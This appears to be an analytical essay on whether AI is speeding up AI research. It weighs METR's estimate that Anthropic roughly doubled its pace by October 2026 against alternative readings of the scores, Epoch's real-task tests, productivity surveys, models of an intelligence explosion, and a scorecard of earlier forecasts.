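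AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Researchers think of a change to how models learn, write the code, train a small model to test it, and then decide whether to try it on a large one. They don't have to wait for cells to grow, but their experiments use a lot of computing power, and no program can verify the results the way Lean verifies a proof.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

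The most direct evidence about the pace comes from METR, the non-profit that guessed AI caused roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Its staff studied the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

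METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement is an index called AECI, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

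METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the line first became steeper. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. It began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor.)

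Claude mostly assists human researchers. Early in 2026 it did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under supervision. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. That sounds more like much faster variation and selection than like a superior reasoner finding the answer, so the culture view explains it at least as well as the intelligence view does.

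Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he says publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

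### Other ways to read the scores

The philosopher Toby Ord offers the strongest objection Rodriguez has seen. One of the models in the series, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line also matched the data quite well.

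Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with its competitors' progress. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

| How to read the scores | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
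| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Ord: allow for a one-off jump | 1.4 times |
| dprkay: a jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 times |

Every figure in the table is above one, so the dispute is about the size of the acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced that it was right. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it couldn't publish, and that the test scores were the part it could. He may well be right, but readers can't assess the unpublished evidence.

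A harder problem is that the scores come mostly from tests whose answers a program or another model can grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures. That measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not recently trained them for those conditions. Progress may therefore be accelerating mainly on the kinds of task that developers train models to do.

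The error could also go the other way. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though AI has been solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of science. By dprkay's figures, the index has recently risen about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before. We can't tell from those figures whether a recent year's 29 points made the models twice as useful to a chemist, ten times as useful, or hardly more useful at all.

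### A test on real research tasks

In November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI gave six recent models less tidy tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary tests.

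In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A company can easily fix the AIs' reliance on first attempts by asking for a hundred more. Their preference for their own work is more serious, because somebody has to choose among the hundred. On the culture view, progress depends on selecting the better variants, and a population of AIs that can't recognise them would mostly accumulate mediocre ones. People still do much of the selecting at Anthropic, which could explain how AI can greatly speed up the company's research while failing to meet a research group's standard by itself.

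The test was small, with only six models and one employer's tasks, and Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger. But it provides a kind of evidence that METR's index leaves out, and it is a reason not to assume that a doubling on graded tests means a doubling everywhere.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, relies largely on how much code its staff produce. Code output per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic accepted.

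Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that it implies at least a doubling of what each researcher gets done. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is coding's share of the work, and everything else stays the same. Eight times the code then doubles output if *s* is a third (8^(1/3) = 2) and raises it 2.8-fold if *s* is a half.

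Kwa assumes that each new line of code is as useful as the old ones and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. When code becomes easier to produce, people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, so the new lines may be less useful.

Employees give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls in October that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

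METR (2026) also surveyed a wider group of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. According to Angels Den, an investors' site, their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

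Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates can be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster.

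METR tried to repeat the experiment, but many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. METR (2026) thinks their absence probably made the measured benefit too low, since they were likely to be the people who gained most from AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed people up more by early 2026, but the most reliable method for measuring the speedup no longer works well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

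### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the Anthropic study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of the whole company, it must be helping individual researchers by a factor of about ten.

Progress in AI comes from using more computing power and from using it more efficiently. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, efficiency has to contribute three units, so research on efficiency must go three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

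Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power are equally important, so progress rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the present figure at about ten times.

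She compares this to giving a researcher ten days for every one that everyone else gets, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

Cotra's tenfold figure is consistent with the employees' own estimate of 12, but hers depends on her assumption that experiments matter as much as labour, and theirs is a guess they gave in Anthropic's polls. If AI also helps people choose better experiments, the same doubling could require a smaller gain in labour.

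If she is roughly right, the result supports both sides. Researchers have become far more productive within about a year. But ten times the labour brought only twice the progress, even in a field where the experiments run on computers. The same increase in labour would presumably achieve less in drug development, where researchers have to wait for patients to recover.

### Would the acceleration feed itself?

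A doubling is not an explosion, in which each improvement in AI would make the next one come sooner.

The economists' research equation gives a condition for this. Let *A* now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises if λ, which allows for duplicated work, is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and falls if λ is smaller.

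With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), each doubling of *A* would cut the growth rate by about two-thirds, so growth would keep slowing. The values for computer chips are very different. Each doubling of chip density took about 15 per cent more research effort than the last, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. With those values, each doubling of *A* would raise the growth rate by 74 per cent. If the first doubling took a year, then under the equation infinitely many more would follow within another 16 months, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow the growth.

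The need for experiments could slow this acceleration. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them stays fixed, λ in effect falls to 0.5. With the chip value of β, the growth rate still rises, but by 23 per cent with each doubling instead of 74. So the case for an explosion depends heavily on whether AI research resembles chip design more than it resembles the rest of the economy.

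The technology writer Ramez Naam made an early version of the sceptical case in 2014. He argued that each gain in intelligence would probably be harder to achieve than the one before, and that large groups of people with computers are already a kind of superhuman intelligence. His example was Intel, where thousands of engineers used powerful chips to design better chips, and progress followed Moore's law rather than becoming an intelligence explosion.

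Intel's example shows that a feedback loop does not always produce runaway progress. But Intel's loop was incomplete, because better chips did not give the company better engineers, or millions of extra ones. AI research can provide both, although a group of AI agents could still have the same coordination problems as a group of engineers.

Computing power is the other possible bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI's progress by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. From 2019 to 2025, this length and the computing power behind the models both grew at constant rates. The paper combines this trend with a theory of how research works to derive that task length must grow in proportion to computing power. If companies could no longer afford to add computing power as quickly, AI's progress would slow too.

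METR's finding is some evidence against this theory, because progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled without faster growth in training. But it doesn't show that the company could have managed with less computing power. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

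Funding does not seem to be running out either. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which allows companies to build better models. But most of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, without either company having to grow faster than before.

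### From mathematics to AI research

Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

The comparison has some merit. Mathematics and AI research both consist largely of work that a machine can do without handling physical objects. In May, one disproof by an OpenAI model was remarkable enough for leading mathematicians to comment on it, and by October the company was releasing 372 results at once. Claude has gone from doing almost none of Anthropic's research to doing about a quarter of it, and if AI research follows the same course as mathematics, this could be the early stage of a much faster rise.

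However, mathematical proofs are easier to check than improvements to AI models. Lean rejects a wrong proof as soon as it checks it, at almost no cost. A change that improves a small AI model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take an expensive training run. OpenAI could try 4,000 mathematical problems and fail at nine in ten, but no company could afford 4,000 large training runs.

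Those problems were also already defined, whereas AI researchers have to decide what to try, and the models in Epoch's test were weak at judging which results were important. I therefore expect AI to take over the parts of AI research that resemble a mathematical problem, such as making a given program run faster, some time before it chooses what to build next. Even that could speed up research a lot, because people could make the important choices and hand over everything else.

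### What forecasters expect

Forecasts show what well-informed people conclude from the evidence, but they add no new measurements. After METR's report, Shlegeris estimated about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, said the report substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, though she calls this the naive extrapolation.

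Patel's forecast is slower, with AI matching the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

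Shlegeris therefore gives superintelligence within one year a higher probability than Erdil gives an explosion within about two. Both had access to METR's report, so they probably disagree less about the recent doubling than about whether it will continue and spread to work that is hard to grade. Erdil's 20 per cent is also high for an event of this size, and it doesn't support the claim that nothing much will happen before 2029.

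Panels of forecasters were more cautious, at least before the events of 2026. In a pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in "effective compute" (computing power combined with how efficiently it is used) would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly and expected the quickest gains from improvements made after a model's main training.

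The panel's threefold threshold and METR's estimate for Anthropic are not directly comparable, since they measure different things. But if one company had already doubled its pace by October 2026, an 8 per cent chance of a threefold speed-up by 2029 looks low.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this forecast. Other forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

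| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of all code by September 2025 (Amodei) | Anthropic put its own share at over 80% in June 2026 | Too fast |
| AI at Nobel level in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) | Famous proofs, but below employee standard in Epoch's test | Probably too fast |
| A 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up in 2026 (Greenblatt) | About 2 times at Anthropic | Too slow |
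| AI research doubles its pace in early 2027 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About 2 times by October 2026 | Slightly too slow |

Opinions about *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an intelligence explosion, have swung back and forth, so one new measurement is evidently a poor reason to declare a forecast like this right or wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum user tdko noted that it could reliably complete tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of that year. This looked like strong evidence that the scenario was too fast. Fifteen months later, METR's result put Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario.

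Anthropic was also slow to recognise its own acceleration. In August 2026 its public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold, the level at which it had promised stronger precautions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has passed the threshold.

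A clear acceleration surprised METR's staff, who had expected diminishing returns and the need for computing power to hold progress back. The forecasts that were too slow mostly overestimated bottlenecks in work that is done on computers and that a machine can grade. The forecasts that were too fast were about general ability, or about how soon people everywhere would change the way they work. Four forecasts aren't enough to establish a pattern, but these errors are what we would expect if the speed of progress depends on how quickly someone can find out whether an idea works.

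These errors support those who expect fast progress in AI research, but they do less to decide between the intelligence view and the culture view. Anthropic got faster by giving more capable models to a community of researchers who already had the code, the computing power and years of accumulated results. A test of the two views would compare how far a stronger model gets alone with how far those researchers get by running more of the older models.
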